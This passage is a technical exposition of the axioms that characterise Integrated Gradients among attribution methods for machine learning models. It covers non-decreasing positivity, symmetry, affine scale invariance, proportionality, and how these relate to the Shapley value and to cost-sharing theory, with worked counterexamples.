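Stretching this path to fit the box between any baseline and any input turns it into a complete attribution method for two features. Like every path method, it satisfies all four axioms, but it is not an ensemble of monotone path methods. The partial derivatives of x₁x₂ are x₂ and x₁, which are never negative on the square, and neither coordinate decreases along a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Every monotone path, and therefore every average of such paths, gives both features non-negative shares of x₁x₂. For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2), the looping path gives (−18, 36).

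Cost sharing excludes such paths by forbidding negative payments. Attribution has to allow negative attributions for functions that decrease, but the 2017 proposition also allows them for functions that never decrease.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two later papers. In 2020, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan repeated the 2017 claim with affine scale invariance as an additional axiom. This axiom does not close the gap, because changes of unit or zero point do not affect attributions along a path that stretches with the box. The counterexample is a path that goes once around the square and then along the diagonal, which gives attributions of (−2/3, 5/3) for x₁x₂².

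Also in 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that any attribution method satisfying linearity and affine scale invariance is the difference between two solutions of cost-sharing problems. For a function of one variable, the rule that assigns F(x′) − F(x) satisfies both axioms, but it is not a valid cost-sharing solution because it assigns a negative charge whenever the cost rises.

### Non-decreasing positivity

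The missing condition is an axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues call non-decreasing positivity (NDP). A function is non-decreasing from the baseline x′ to the input x if it never decreases along any monotone path from x′ to x. Along such a path, a feature decreases if its input value is below its baseline value. NDP requires that no attribution is negative for such a function. With baseline zero and positive inputs, NDP is the positivity axiom that Samet and Tauman used for prices in 1982.

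The repaired theorem covers models with continuous derivatives. For a fixed baseline, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity (NDP) if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. It follows from the formula that these ensembles satisfy the four conditions, since a monotone path gives no negative share when F is non-decreasing from x′ to x. The proof of the converse turns the attribution problem into a cost-sharing problem.

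The proof first shows that the attributions depend only on how F behaves in the box between x′ and x. If G and H agree in the box, then G − H and H − G are both zero there, so both are non-decreasing from x′ to x. By NDP, neither has a negative attribution. By linearity, the attributions of G − H are the negatives of those of H − G, so they are all zero, and G and H have the same attributions. We can therefore ignore the rest of the input space, then shift and reflect the box so that the baseline becomes zero and every feature increases from the baseline to the input. Subtracting the constant F(x′) makes the function zero at the baseline.

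F may still decrease inside the box. But its derivatives are continuous and therefore bounded on the box, so adding a steep enough linear function L gives a sum F + L that never decreases. NDP guarantees non-negative shares for all such functions, so Friedman's theorem applies: the attributions of F + L are an average over monotone paths, with the same probability distribution for every F. By linearity, dummy and completeness, the method gives each feature its own term of L, and so does every path. Subtracting these terms from both sides shows that the attributions of F are the same average over paths.

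One example is F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − x₁, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). F never rises as x₁ increases. Adding L = x₁ produces x₁x₂, for which an ensemble gives attributions (s, 1 − s) for some s between 0 and 1. Subtracting L's attributions, (1, 0), leaves (s − 1, 1 − s) for F. IG, with s = 1/2, gives (−1/2, 1/2), while the looping path gives (−2, 2).

The example shows that NDP also limits the size of negative shares. In the square, the slope of F with respect to x₁ lies between −1 and 0, and x₁ rises by 1, so with NDP feature 1's share must lie between −1 and 0. In general, given the other axioms, a feature's share must lie between the smallest and largest slopes of F with respect to that feature in the box, each multiplied by the change in the feature. The looping path's −2 falls outside this range because the path counts the same change several times.

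Sun and Sundararajan's conditional nonnegativity axiom looks stronger than NDP because it applies to each feature separately, however F behaves in the others. For example, x₁x₂ − 5x₂ rises with x₁ and falls with x₂ on the unit square, so conditional nonnegativity requires a non-negative share for feature 1, but NDP does not apply directly.

But adding 5x₂ gives x₁x₂, which never decreases, so NDP requires feature 1's share to be non-negative. By linearity and dummy, adding 5x₂ does not change that share. Lundstrom and colleagues use this argument to derive the feature-by-feature condition from NDP for all functions with bounded slopes, so the two axioms are equivalent for such functions, given linearity and dummy. The condition missing from the 2017 proposition was already in the 2011 paper, which Sundararajan co-wrote. But the 2011 paper's suspected counterpart of Friedman's theorem involved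 only additivity and dummy.

It seems reasonable that a feature should not receive a negative attribution if moving it towards its input value can only raise the output, but NDP excludes some methods that people use. Xu and colleagues propose a path that gradually removes blur from an image, along which a pixel can brighten and later darken. Conductance, a measure of the importance of internal neurons, also follows paths that need not be monotone.

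The repaired theorem still allows many methods. For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2), it allows every division from (0, 18) to (18, 0), including those given by IG, the Shapley value and serial cost sharing. A method can even use different paths for different inputs.

### Paths that double back

The counterexamples to the 2017 claim are path methods, so a weaker version of the claim might still be true. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that, without NDP, the methods that satisfy the other axioms are exactly the ensembles of path methods, monotone or not, whose paths have bounded length for each baseline and input.

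Without the bound on length, the average may not exist. For the function x₁x₂ on the unit square, each clockwise trip around the boundary moves one unit of credit from feature 2 to feature 1. If a path with 2ᵏ trips has probability 1/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, each k adds one unit to feature 1's average share, making it infinite.

The conjecture holds if each feature can take only finitely many values, as in the grid argument above. Without NDP, the weights on the edges can be negative, but they must still balance at every intermediate point. A negative weight corresponds to travelling backwards along the edge. Routes that go around the squares of the grid a suitable number of times can then reproduce any set of balanced weights.

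The claim fails for smooth functions of continuous features. We can construct a counterexample by choosing a point p in the box between baseline and input, then adding the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ at p to feature 1's IG attribution and subtracting it from feature 2's. The total does not change, so completeness still holds. The modified method is linear in F, depends only on the function, and satisfies dummy because the mixed derivative is zero if F does not depend on one of the two features.

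This rule is not an ensemble of the required kind. To show this, let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ sin(kx₂)/k, with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) and p = (0, 0). The derivative of F with respect to x₁ is at most 1/k in absolute value, so a path of length at most L attributes at most L/k to feature 1, and so does any average over such paths. The mixed derivative at p is 1, and IG₁ is at most 1/k in absolute value, so the rule attributes at least 1 − 1/k to feature 1, which is more than L/k when k is large.

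The rule is nevertheless a limit of path methods. By Green's theorem, going once around a small square of side s near p moves about s² times the mixed derivative from one feature's attribution to the other's. Going around 1/s² times moves the whole mixed derivative, but the path is then at least 4/s long, which grows without bound as the square shrinks.

This counterexample requires second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at their kinks, so it does not settle the conjecture for all the networks that Lundstrom and colleagues had in mind. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) build on the theorem with NDP and monotone paths.

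### Networks with kinks

The repaired theorem requires continuous derivatives, which excludes networks with ReLU or max layers. Lundstrom and colleagues extend it to networks whose layers are either ReLU or real-analytic functions (those that equal a power series near every point, such as linear layers, sigmoids and softmax). This covers max layers because max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

They show that the kinks of such a network have zero volume in the box between baseline and input. But a path also has zero volume, so it can lie entirely within the kinks. For example, IG is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1) because the straight path between them runs along the kink at x₁ = x₂.

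The extension theorem concerns a method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP and applies to all smooth models. The method's attributions for smooth models determine a distribution over monotone paths for each baseline and input. The same distribution also gives the attributions for a network with kinks, on two conditions:

- The method gives an attribution for this network, baseline and input.
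- Almost every path, according to the distribution, spends no time on the kinks.

The 2022 version of the second condition requires the part of the path on the kinks to be a "null set", without specifying a measure. In two or more dimensions, every path has zero volume, so the condition would exclude no paths if it referred to volume. The 2025 version makes clear that it refers to the time t, so a path may cross a kink at isolated moments but may not travel along one.

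In the proof, Lundstrom and colleagues construct smooth models F₁, F₂, … whose slopes in feature i stay below that of F but approach it everywhere except on the kinks. Then F − Fₘ never falls as feature i moves towards its input value, so the feature-by-feature form of NDP implies that feature i's share in F is at least its share in Fₘ. The theorem for smooth models expresses the share in Fₘ as an average over paths, which tends to the corresponding average for F. Approximating from above gives the opposite inequality, so feature i's share in F equals the average for F.

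For IG, the distribution puts all its weight on the straight line. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), the theorem applies at the input (1, 0.99), where IG gives (1, 0), and at (1, 1.01), where it gives (0, 1.01). A tiny change in the input moves all the credit from one feature to the other. Lundstrom and colleagues use |x₁ − x₂| to show the same kind of jump.

The axioms do not determine the attributions at (1, 1) itself. Suppose one method takes the limit of the attributions along paths that bend slightly below the diagonal, where x₁ > x₂, and a second does the same with paths that bend slightly above it. Both agree with IG on every smooth model, but for the maximum, the first gives (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1).

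Software still returns a number in such cases, commonly by setting the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. If the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the result is (0, 1), but if it uses ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, the result is (1, 0). A numerical calculation of IG can therefore violate implementation invariance even though the formula satisfies it wherever it is defined.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also study replacing each ReLU with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + exp(αz))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. The IG attributions of the smoothed network converge to those of the original if the part of the straight line that lies in a set of exceptional points, which includes the kinks, has zero length.

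The condition matters here too. Smoothing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives slopes of 1/2 for both features everywhere on the diagonal, so the attributions at (1, 1) are (1/2, 1/2) for every α. This is also the limit of the Shapley values when each feature is split into many small players. But ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ computes the same maximum, since applying ReLU a second time changes nothing. On the diagonal, the inner softplus outputs ln 2/α, and the outer softplus has slope 2/3 at that value. The slope of the smoothed network with respect to x₁ is then 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, and the attributions are (1/3, 2/3), again for every α.

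## Symmetry and scale invariance single out the straight line

The theorem with NDP still allows every average of monotone paths, so further axioms are needed to single out IG. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues used a single further axiom, symmetry. Two features are symmetric in F if swapping their values never changes the output. A method is symmetry-preserving if it gives two such features equal attributions whenever they have equal input values and equal baseline values. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both rise from 0 to 1 in the model Sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), they should get equal attributions. Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that IG is the only path method with this property.

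Lerma and Lucas (2021) showed in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the theorem is false. Symmetry restricts a path only when two features share both their input value and their baseline value.

### What symmetry requires of a path

Suppose features 1 and 2 both go from 0 to 1. For F = x₁x₂, feature 1's share is the area under the path in the unit square, and feature 2's share is the area above it. A path that stays on one side of the diagonal gives unequal shares and so violates symmetry.

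A path that crosses the diagonal can still have equal areas, so the general proof needs another function. Suppose feature 1 is larger than feature 2 during some period, and let g and h be the values the two features share at its start and end. Let F equal x₁x₂ when this product is between g² and h², and be constant below and above that range. F is symmetric, and on a monotone path it changes only during the chosen period. In that period, each feature's attribution grows at a rate equal to the feature's own rate of increase times the other feature's value. Because feature 1 is larger, feature 2 gets the larger attribution, which violates symmetry. The two features must therefore stay equal along the whole path.

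This version of the proof comes from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. The 2017 proof uses a similar function, but Lerma and Lucas point out that its definition is inconsistent because it gives two values when one feature is below the chosen range and the other is above it.

The argument does not apply to features with different values. In a photograph with a black baseline, two equally bright pixels must brighten together, but a third, brighter pixel can follow a different path. In a table of continuous measurements, exact ties are rare, so symmetry restricts the path for hardly any inputs.

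Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple counterexample. With Δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ′, let the path be

γᵢ(t) = xᵢ′ + Δᵢ · t^(Δᵢ²).

Two features with the same input and baseline values have the same exponent, so they move together and the method preserves symmetry. Features that change by different amounts move at different rates. For F = x₁x₂ with input (1, 0.5) and baseline (0, 0), the path is (t, 0.5t^0.25). Feature 2 covers half of its distance by t = 1/16, when feature 1 has covered only a sixteenth. The attributions are

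A₁ = ∫₀¹ 0.5t^0.25 dt = 0.4 and A₂ = ∫₀¹ t · 0.125t^(−0.75) dt = 0.1,

while IG gives (0.25, 0.25).

Lerma and Lucas's own counterexample adds a quadratic term to the straight line, which vanishes when the two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. They describe these paths as monotone, but some are not. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), feature 1 first falls to about −0.56 and then rises to 1. The path with exponents Δᵢ² is always monotone.

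Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would keep straight lines unless there is a justification for abandoning them. Sundararajan and colleagues had also defended the straight line as the simplest path. That defence still holds, but it relies on a preference for simplicity and does not follow from symmetry.

### Attempts to extend symmetry

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom that covers features with different values. If F is symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline must swap their attributions. For example, feature 1's attribution at (2, 1) with baseline (1, 0) must equal feature 2's attribution at (1, 2) with baseline (0, 1).

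The stronger axiom still does not single out the straight line. Suppose a method uses the straight line everywhere except in these two problems, changing x₁ before x₂ in the first and x₂ before x₁ in the second. Its attributions for x₁x₂ are (0, 2) and (2, 0), while IG gives (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). Both methods satisfy the axiom because it only compares a problem with its mirror image. Any path for the first problem is allowed if the second uses the reflected path. The path with exponents Δᵢ² also satisfies the axiom, since it applies the same formula to every feature.

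Other researchers let the path depend on the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that symmetric features receive equal attributions if their values stay equal along the path, and uses this to argue that its path preserves symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) makes a similar claim for shortest paths under a model-dependent distance. It also repeats the 2017 claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every function.

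The claim about shortest paths holds if the shortest path is unique. But a symmetric model may have a steep region on the line x₁ = x₂, with two equally short paths around it, one on each side, and choosing either path breaks the symmetry.

### Affine scale invariance

The counterexample with exponents Δᵢ² is flawed because its attributions depend on the units. Suppose a model multiplies x₁ by the temperature in degrees Celsius, and x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while the temperature rises from 0 °C to 1 °C. Both changes equal 1, so the path is straight and each feature gets 0.5. In Fahrenheit, the temperature rises from 32 to 33.8, a change of 1.8, so its exponent is 1.8² = 3.24. Temperature now rises later along the path than x₁, so it gets about 0.76 and x₁ gets about 0.24.

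Affine scale invariance (ASI) rules this out. Let T be a change of unit and zero point for one feature, which replaces xᵢ with cxᵢ + d for some c ≠ 0. ASI requires that

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹).

The function F∘T⁻¹ converts the feature back to its old unit and then applies F. For example, if T converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, F∘T⁻¹ takes a temperature in Celsius, converts it to Fahrenheit and applies F.

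Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also motivate ASI with temperature scales, but their printed formula applies the conversion to the model where it should apply the inverse. Lundstrom and colleagues note the same error in other work. Taken literally, the formula would conflict with completeness. If F(x) = x and the temperature rises from 0 °C to 10 °C, the output rises by 10 before the change to Fahrenheit and by 32.4 after it, because the formula applies the conversion twice.

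For a path method, ASI fixes one path shape for all inputs. If every feature changes, suitable units and zero points turn the baseline into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1, …, 1). The attributions must then match those of the path between these two points. Converting back to the original units gives

γᵢ(t) = xᵢ′ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · sᵢ(t),

where sᵢ(t) is the fraction of its total change that feature i has completed at time t. These fractions cannot depend on the input or the baseline.

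ASI allows the shape to be curved. For example, s₁ = t and s₂ = t² give the curve (3t, 2t²) from the earlier comparison of paths. This choice satisfies ASI, but it violates symmetry because its attributions for x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (1/3, 2/3). The path with exponents Δᵢ² satisfies symmetry but violates ASI.

### The 2025 theorem

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both ASI and symmetry. The theorem covers smooth models, and also networks with ReLU and max layers wherever IG is defined.

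The proof starts with features that all go from 0 to 1. By symmetry, every pair of features stays equal along the path, so the path is the diagonal. The speed along it can vary without affecting the attributions. By ASI, the path between any other baseline and input is this diagonal stretched to fit, which is still a straight line. This step assumes that the model accepts inputs with values 0 and 1, as it does if pixels are scaled to that range.

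Features with the same value in the baseline and the input need separate treatment, because rescaling cannot turn a change of zero into a change of 1. A monotone path keeps these features at their baseline values, so they get zero attribution, as under IG. The other features still move together. If only one feature changes, it gets the whole difference in output by completeness.

When a network has kinks, completeness needs more careful treatment than the 2017 paper gave it. Lerma and Lucas give the example of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. IG would therefore attribute nothing to its input. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions that have bounded slopes and are differentiable at almost every point of the path.

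In the earlier example of x₁x₂ at (1, 0.5), we can measure each feature as a fraction of its change, so that u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = 2x₂. The function becomes 0.5u₁u₂, which is symmetric, and the input becomes (1, 1). The two axioms therefore require the attributions (0.25, 0.25) and exclude (0.4, 0.1) for any method, whether or not it uses a path.

For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2), the same step gives 18u₁²u₂, which is not symmetric, so the axioms alone do not determine how to divide the 18 between the two variables. But if a method must use the same path for all functions, the symmetric functions force that path to be the diagonal, which gives attributions of (12, 6).

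The two axioms are stricter together than either is alone. Symmetry applies only to features that have the same values, but ASI lets us choose units in which an income and a temperature both go from 0 to 1. Half the change in income must then be equivalent to half the change in temperature along the path.

### The single-path assumption

The conclusion no longer follows if a method may average over several paths. The Shapley value, for example, averages over n! monotone paths. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version baseline Shapley because absent features take their baseline values. They list symmetry and ASI among its properties. It satisfies ASI because changing units does not affect the outputs at the corners of the box between baseline and input.

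Baseline Shapley divides x₁²x₂ into (9, 9). Any weighted average of IG and baseline Shapley also satisfies both axioms, so the axioms allow every division between (9, 9) and (12, 6).

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the Shapley value also satisfies their axioms if averaging over paths is allowed. Their example is min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller value, so IG gives it the whole increase of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They considered the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

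They objected to the Shapley value mainly because it takes too much computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! orders. Sampling a few orders helps, but each order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, while IG needs 20 to 300 gradients in total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise introduce the single path as the kind of ensemble that takes the least computation.

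This practical argument is good for images but weaker for small tables. With 10 features, computing the exact Shapley value requires the model's output at 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points, which is manageable for most models.

Other methods besides the Shapley value also satisfy both axioms. For two features, one can average the attributions along the curve s₁ = t, s₂ = t² and its mirror image, s₁ = t², s₂ = t. This takes about twice as much computation as IG and divides x₁²x₂ into (11.7, 6.3). For n features, the same approach uses n paths, each with a different feature ahead of the rest, while the Shapley value uses n!.

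Sundararajan and colleagues also worried that the Shapley value evaluates the network at combinations of input and baseline unlike its training data. That is a reason to avoid the corners of the box, but not to reject a slightly curved path.

The amount of computation a method needs does not affect whether (12, 6) is the right division. Someone who considers (9, 9) correct can still use IG as a fast approximation, but would then have to ask how large its error is. The single-path assumption is therefore different in kind from symmetry and ASI, which are conditions on the attributions themselves. Other theorems in the 2025 paper use different axioms and do not assume a single path.

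### Nonlinear changes of scale

ASI covers only changes of unit and zero point. Standardising a feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation leaves the IG attributions unchanged, provided the model is adjusted to compute the same outputs. Nonlinear changes, such as the common log transform, can alter the attributions, as in the earlier box example, where the area of the base replaced its side.

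Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (1, 1) and input (4, 2), so that the output rises from 1 to 8. On the straight line (1 + 3t, 1 + t),

IG₁ = 3 · ∫₀¹ (1 + t) dt = 4.5 and IG₂ = ∫₀¹ (1 + 3t) dt = 2.5.

If we instead record the features as u₁ = ln x₁ and u₂ = ln x₂, the function becomes exp(u₁ + u₂), and its two partial derivatives are always equal. IG therefore divides the 7 units in proportion to the changes in u₁ and u₂, which are 2 ln 2 and ln 2. In the original coordinates, the path is now the curve (4ᵗ, 2ᵗ).

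| Method | Original features | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 4.5, 2.5 | 14/3, 7/3 |
| Baseline Shapley | 4.5, 2.5 | 4.5, 2.5 |

As with the box, baseline Shapley does not change. In both versions, x₁ adds 3 if it changes first and 6 if it changes second, for an average of 4.5.

Both IG results are defensible. The logarithmic version gives equal credit for each doubling, and x₁ doubles twice while x₂ doubles once. This may suit prices or incomes, which people often compare in percentages. But the axioms do not determine the scale, so the analyst has to choose one before IG gives a unique result.

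In *Ordinal cost sharing*, the economist Sprumont (1998) removed this choice with an axiom called ordinality, which requires that cost shares stay the same under essentially any increasing change of a measuring scale. He used it to characterise the Shapley-Shubik rule, the cost-sharing counterpart of baseline Shapley, and noted that Aumann-Shapley violates it.

*Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) repeats one of his examples, in which the cost of travelling distances t₁ and t₂ from two places is t₁ + √t₂ + t₁√t₂. At (1, 1), the Aumann-Shapley shares are (5/3, 4/3). If t₁ and t₂ measure time instead, the cost becomes t₁ + t₂ + t₁t₂ and the shares become (3/2, 3/2).

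No monotone path method can satisfy both ordinality and symmetry. Symmetry forces the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to be the diagonal, and the box example shows that the diagonal's attributions change when the area replaces the side. A method that satisfies symmetry and keeps attributions the same under a change to logarithms must therefore average over several paths or let the path depend on the model.

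Sprumont took the second approach for two agents, and Wang and Zhu extended his method to any number. The method uses a path along which each good's charge grows at a constant rate. For x₁x₂ from (1, 1) to (4, 2), it gives charges of (14/3, 7/3) in both the original and the logarithmic coordinates.

The method satisfies both ordinality and average-cost pricing. No additive method that satisfies dummy can do this, so the method is not additive. It is also hard to apply to neural networks, because Wang and Zhu's existence theorem requires every marginal cost to stay above some positive number, and a network's partial derivatives can be zero or negative.

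## Proportionality, monotonicity and monomials: three further characterisations

The theorem based on symmetry and affine scale invariance (ASI) applies only to single-path methods, so it excludes the Shapley value by assumption. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove three theorems that assume nothing about paths. Each instead requires the attributions to meet a condition that IG satisfies and the Shapley value does not.

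### Proportionality

Proportionality is the counterpart of average-cost pricing. If the baseline is zero and F depends only on the sum of the features, so that F(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₙ), each attribution must be proportional to the feature's value.

Let F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³, with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), so the attributions must sum to 64. Proportionality requires (48, 16). IG satisfies this because both partial derivatives equal 48t² along the straight-line path (3t, t), which integrates to 16 per unit of either feature. Under the Shapley value, feature 1 adds 27 when it changes first and 63 when it changes second, so it gets 45 and feature 2 gets 19, which is 15 per unit of feature 1 and 19 per unit of feature 2.

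The argument for proportionality is that the result should not depend on how a dataset groups amounts of the same thing. The Shapley value does depend on this, as in the earlier example of household income. Here, splitting the feature with value 3 into three features with value 1 would raise their total share from 45 to 48.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, ASI, non-decreasing positivity (NDP) and proportionality. The theorem covers smooth models, and networks with ReLU and max layers wherever IG is defined.

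The proof can follow Samet and Tauman's proof for prices. Proportionality and ASI determine the attributions for powers of weighted sums, linearity extends the result to all polynomials, and NDP extends it to other functions.

As in their theorem, dummy follows from the other axioms. For example, the function x₂ equals 2(x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ + x₂). At (3, 1), proportionality gives the attributions (3, 1) for x₁ + x₂ and, after a change of unit, (6, 1) for 2x₁ + x₂. The attributions for the function x₂ are therefore 2 · (3, 1) − (6, 1) = (0, 1), so feature 1 gets zero.

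### The 2020 argument and its repair

Sundararajan and Najmi had already claimed that IG is the only method satisfying linearity, dummy, symmetry, ASI and proportionality. They used ASI to move the baseline to zero and make every input value positive. A function with bounded slopes is the difference of two functions that never decrease, F = F⁺ − F⁻, so by linearity its attributions are those of F⁺ minus those of F⁻. They then treated F⁺ and F⁻ as two cost-sharing problems, to which Friedman and Moulin's theorem on Aumann-Shapley pricing would apply.

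But that theorem covers only methods that never give negative attributions. Linearity and ASI do not guarantee this, as the rule F(x′) − F(x) from Lundstrom and colleagues shows. NDP guarantees it by requiring nonnegative attributions for both F⁺ and F⁻.

The counterexample refutes the general reduction to cost sharing but not the claim about IG, because the rule violates completeness. Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of how the attribution problem is framed. Their claim needs it, since doubling every IG attribution would satisfy the five axioms they list. With completeness, their axioms determine IG uniquely for polynomials, because the argument from powers of weighted sums does not use positivity. The missing condition matters only for the step from polynomials to other functions. The gap is therefore narrower than in the 2017 claim about path methods, which fails even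 for x₁x₂.

### Features that differ in kind

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate proportionality with investors who put money into a common fund. If the return depends only on the total, each investor's payout should be proportional to the amount they put in. They add that this reasoning does not apply when people contribute different kinds of things, and that the axiom looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning.

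Years and dollars can't meaningfully be added, but a model may convert both into a common quantity. For example, logistic regression computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features, then converts them into a probability with the sigmoid function. Proportionality and ASI together require the change in probability to be divided in proportion to each feature's contribution to the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds start at 0, age adds 3 and income adds 1. The probability rises by about 0.48, from 0.5 to about 0.98. IG attributes about 0.36 to age and 0.12 to income, while the Shapley value attributes about 0.35 and 0.13. Proportionality is plausible here because age and income affect the output only through the sum of their contributions to the log-odds.

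Many models have no such common quantity. If a firm's spending is an amount times a price, nobody would calculate the square of the amount plus the price. But the product is

x₁x₂ = ½ [(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²],

so linearity ties its attributions to those of a function without practical meaning. For x₁x₂ this makes no difference, since IG and the Shapley value agree. For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2), a similar combination of powers is what forces (12, 6). Someone who accepts proportionality only for features of the same kind can still prefer (9, 9) when the features differ in kind.

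### Symmetric monotonicity

Young's theorem on producer incentives compares the prices of goods by their marginal costs. In attribution, the counterpart of a price is the attribution per unit of change, Aᵢ/Δᵢ, where Δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ′. Dividing by Δᵢ also corrects the sign for features that decrease. If F is increasing in a feature and that feature falls from 5 to 3, its attribution is negative, but so is Δᵢ, and the ratio is positive.

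Symmetric monotonicity has two parts:

- If features i and j both change, and ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ everywhere in the box between baseline and input, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F)/Δᵢ ≤ Aⱼ(x, x′, G)/Δⱼ.
- If feature i does not change, its attribution is zero.

The second part is the limit of the first. If the slope of F in feature i lies between c and d, then, with completeness and dummy, the attribution per unit also lies between c and d. The attribution therefore shrinks to zero as Δᵢ does.

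Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for analytic functions, IG is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. The proof starts with monomials, which are products of powers such as x₁²x₂. With baseline zero, the slope of x₁²x₂ in feature 1 is 2x₁x₂, which is also the slope of x₁x₂² in feature 2. The axiom applies in both directions, so the two attributions per unit are equal. The second monomial has one power of x₁ fewer. Another step of the same kind leads to x₂³/3, where feature 2 gets everything by dummy and completeness. At the input (3, 2), the attributions follow in reverse order:

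| Function | Value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 2 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂³/3 | 8/3 | 0 | 8/3 | 4/3 |
| x₁x₂² | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| x₁²x₂ | 18 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Feature 1 changes by 3, so in the second and third rows it gets three times the last entry of the row above, and feature 2 gets the rest. With more features, each step lowers another feature's exponent by one and raises the last feature's exponent by one, until only a power of the last feature remains.

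Linearity extends the result to all polynomials. For any other analytic function F, the proof uses a polynomial P whose slope in feature i stays within ε of F's. Then P − εxᵢ has a smaller slope than F and P + εxᵢ has a larger one, so feature i's attribution per unit in F lies between its values for these two polynomials. Both values approach the value IG gives for F as ε shrinks. P need not be close to F, since the two may differ by any function of the other features.

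Young did not assume additivity, and the theorem for attribution does not need linearity either, because the same chain of comparisons works for a whole polynomial. But unlike Young's theorem, it does need dummy, because features can move in opposite directions, whereas in cost sharing every demand rises from zero. Suppose feature 1 rises by 1 and feature 2 falls by 1. A rule could add 1 to feature 1's IG attribution and subtract 1 from feature 2's. Both attributions per unit of change then increase by 1, so all the comparisons still hold, and the total stays the same. But the rule violates dummy, since it gives nonzero attributions to the features of a constant function.

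### Comparing slopes in different units

The axiom compares slopes that may have different units, such as output per dollar and output per degree. A slope of 1 per degree Celsius exceeds a slope of 0.8 per dollar, but the same slope is about 0.56 per degree Fahrenheit, which is less than 0.8. This causes no contradiction, because the attribution per degree changes by the same factor.

Measuring each feature as a fraction uᵢ of its total change also avoids mixed units. Every slope is then measured in output per full change of a feature. If a method satisfies linearity and ASI, symmetric monotonicity in these units implies symmetric monotonicity in all other units.

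The disagreement with the Shapley value remains in these units. As in the earlier comparison of x₁²x₂ with x₁³/3, two equal slopes can depend on another feature's value in one function and on the feature's own value in the other. The axiom treats these cases alike, but the Shapley value does not, because it uses every intermediate value of the feature being changed and only the start and end values of the others. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the other features' intermediate values should count, and changing the units cannot settle that.

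### Monotonicity for networks with kinks

Symmetric monotonicity places no restriction on functions without derivatives. For networks with ReLU and max layers, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer two extensions. One adds NDP, which allows smooth functions to bound the network's slopes from above and below. The other replaces derivatives with difference quotients. At every point, for small enough steps, the change in F per unit step in feature i must not exceed the change in G per unit step in feature j. Comparing with the zero function shows that this version implies NDP.

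The paper treats it as immediate that the second version implies the original axiom for smooth functions, but the proof needs one more argument. For example, x₁²x₂ has the same slope in feature 1 as x₁x₂² has in feature 2, but their difference quotients usually differ, and which is larger depends on the direction of the step. Adding εxⱼ to G makes its slope in feature j strictly larger, so the comparison of difference quotients holds for small steps. By linearity, dummy and completeness, the extra term raises feature j's attribution per unit by ε, and letting ε go to zero gives the original axiom.

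### Dividing monomials by their exponents

The last of the three theorems takes the division of monomials as its starting point. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example is

F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₁′)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x₂′),

where both features rise by 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because the output stays at zero until both have changed. IG gives feature 1 a share of 100/101 and feature 2 a share of 1/101.

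In general, let feature i have exponent mᵢ, and let M be the sum of the exponents. At time t on the straight line, the slope in feature i times its total change is mᵢtᴹ⁻¹F(x). The integral of tᴹ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/M, so

IGᵢ = (mᵢ/M) · F(x).

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call equal division naive and consider division by exponents equitable, because feature 1's change appears as a factor 100 times in the calculation. Sensitivity to small changes also favours division by exponents. Increasing feature 1's change by 0.1% raises the output by about 10.5%, while the same increase for feature 2 raises it by 0.1%. But neither feature has any effect alone. The exponent also depends on how the dataset records a feature, as the earlier box example shows.

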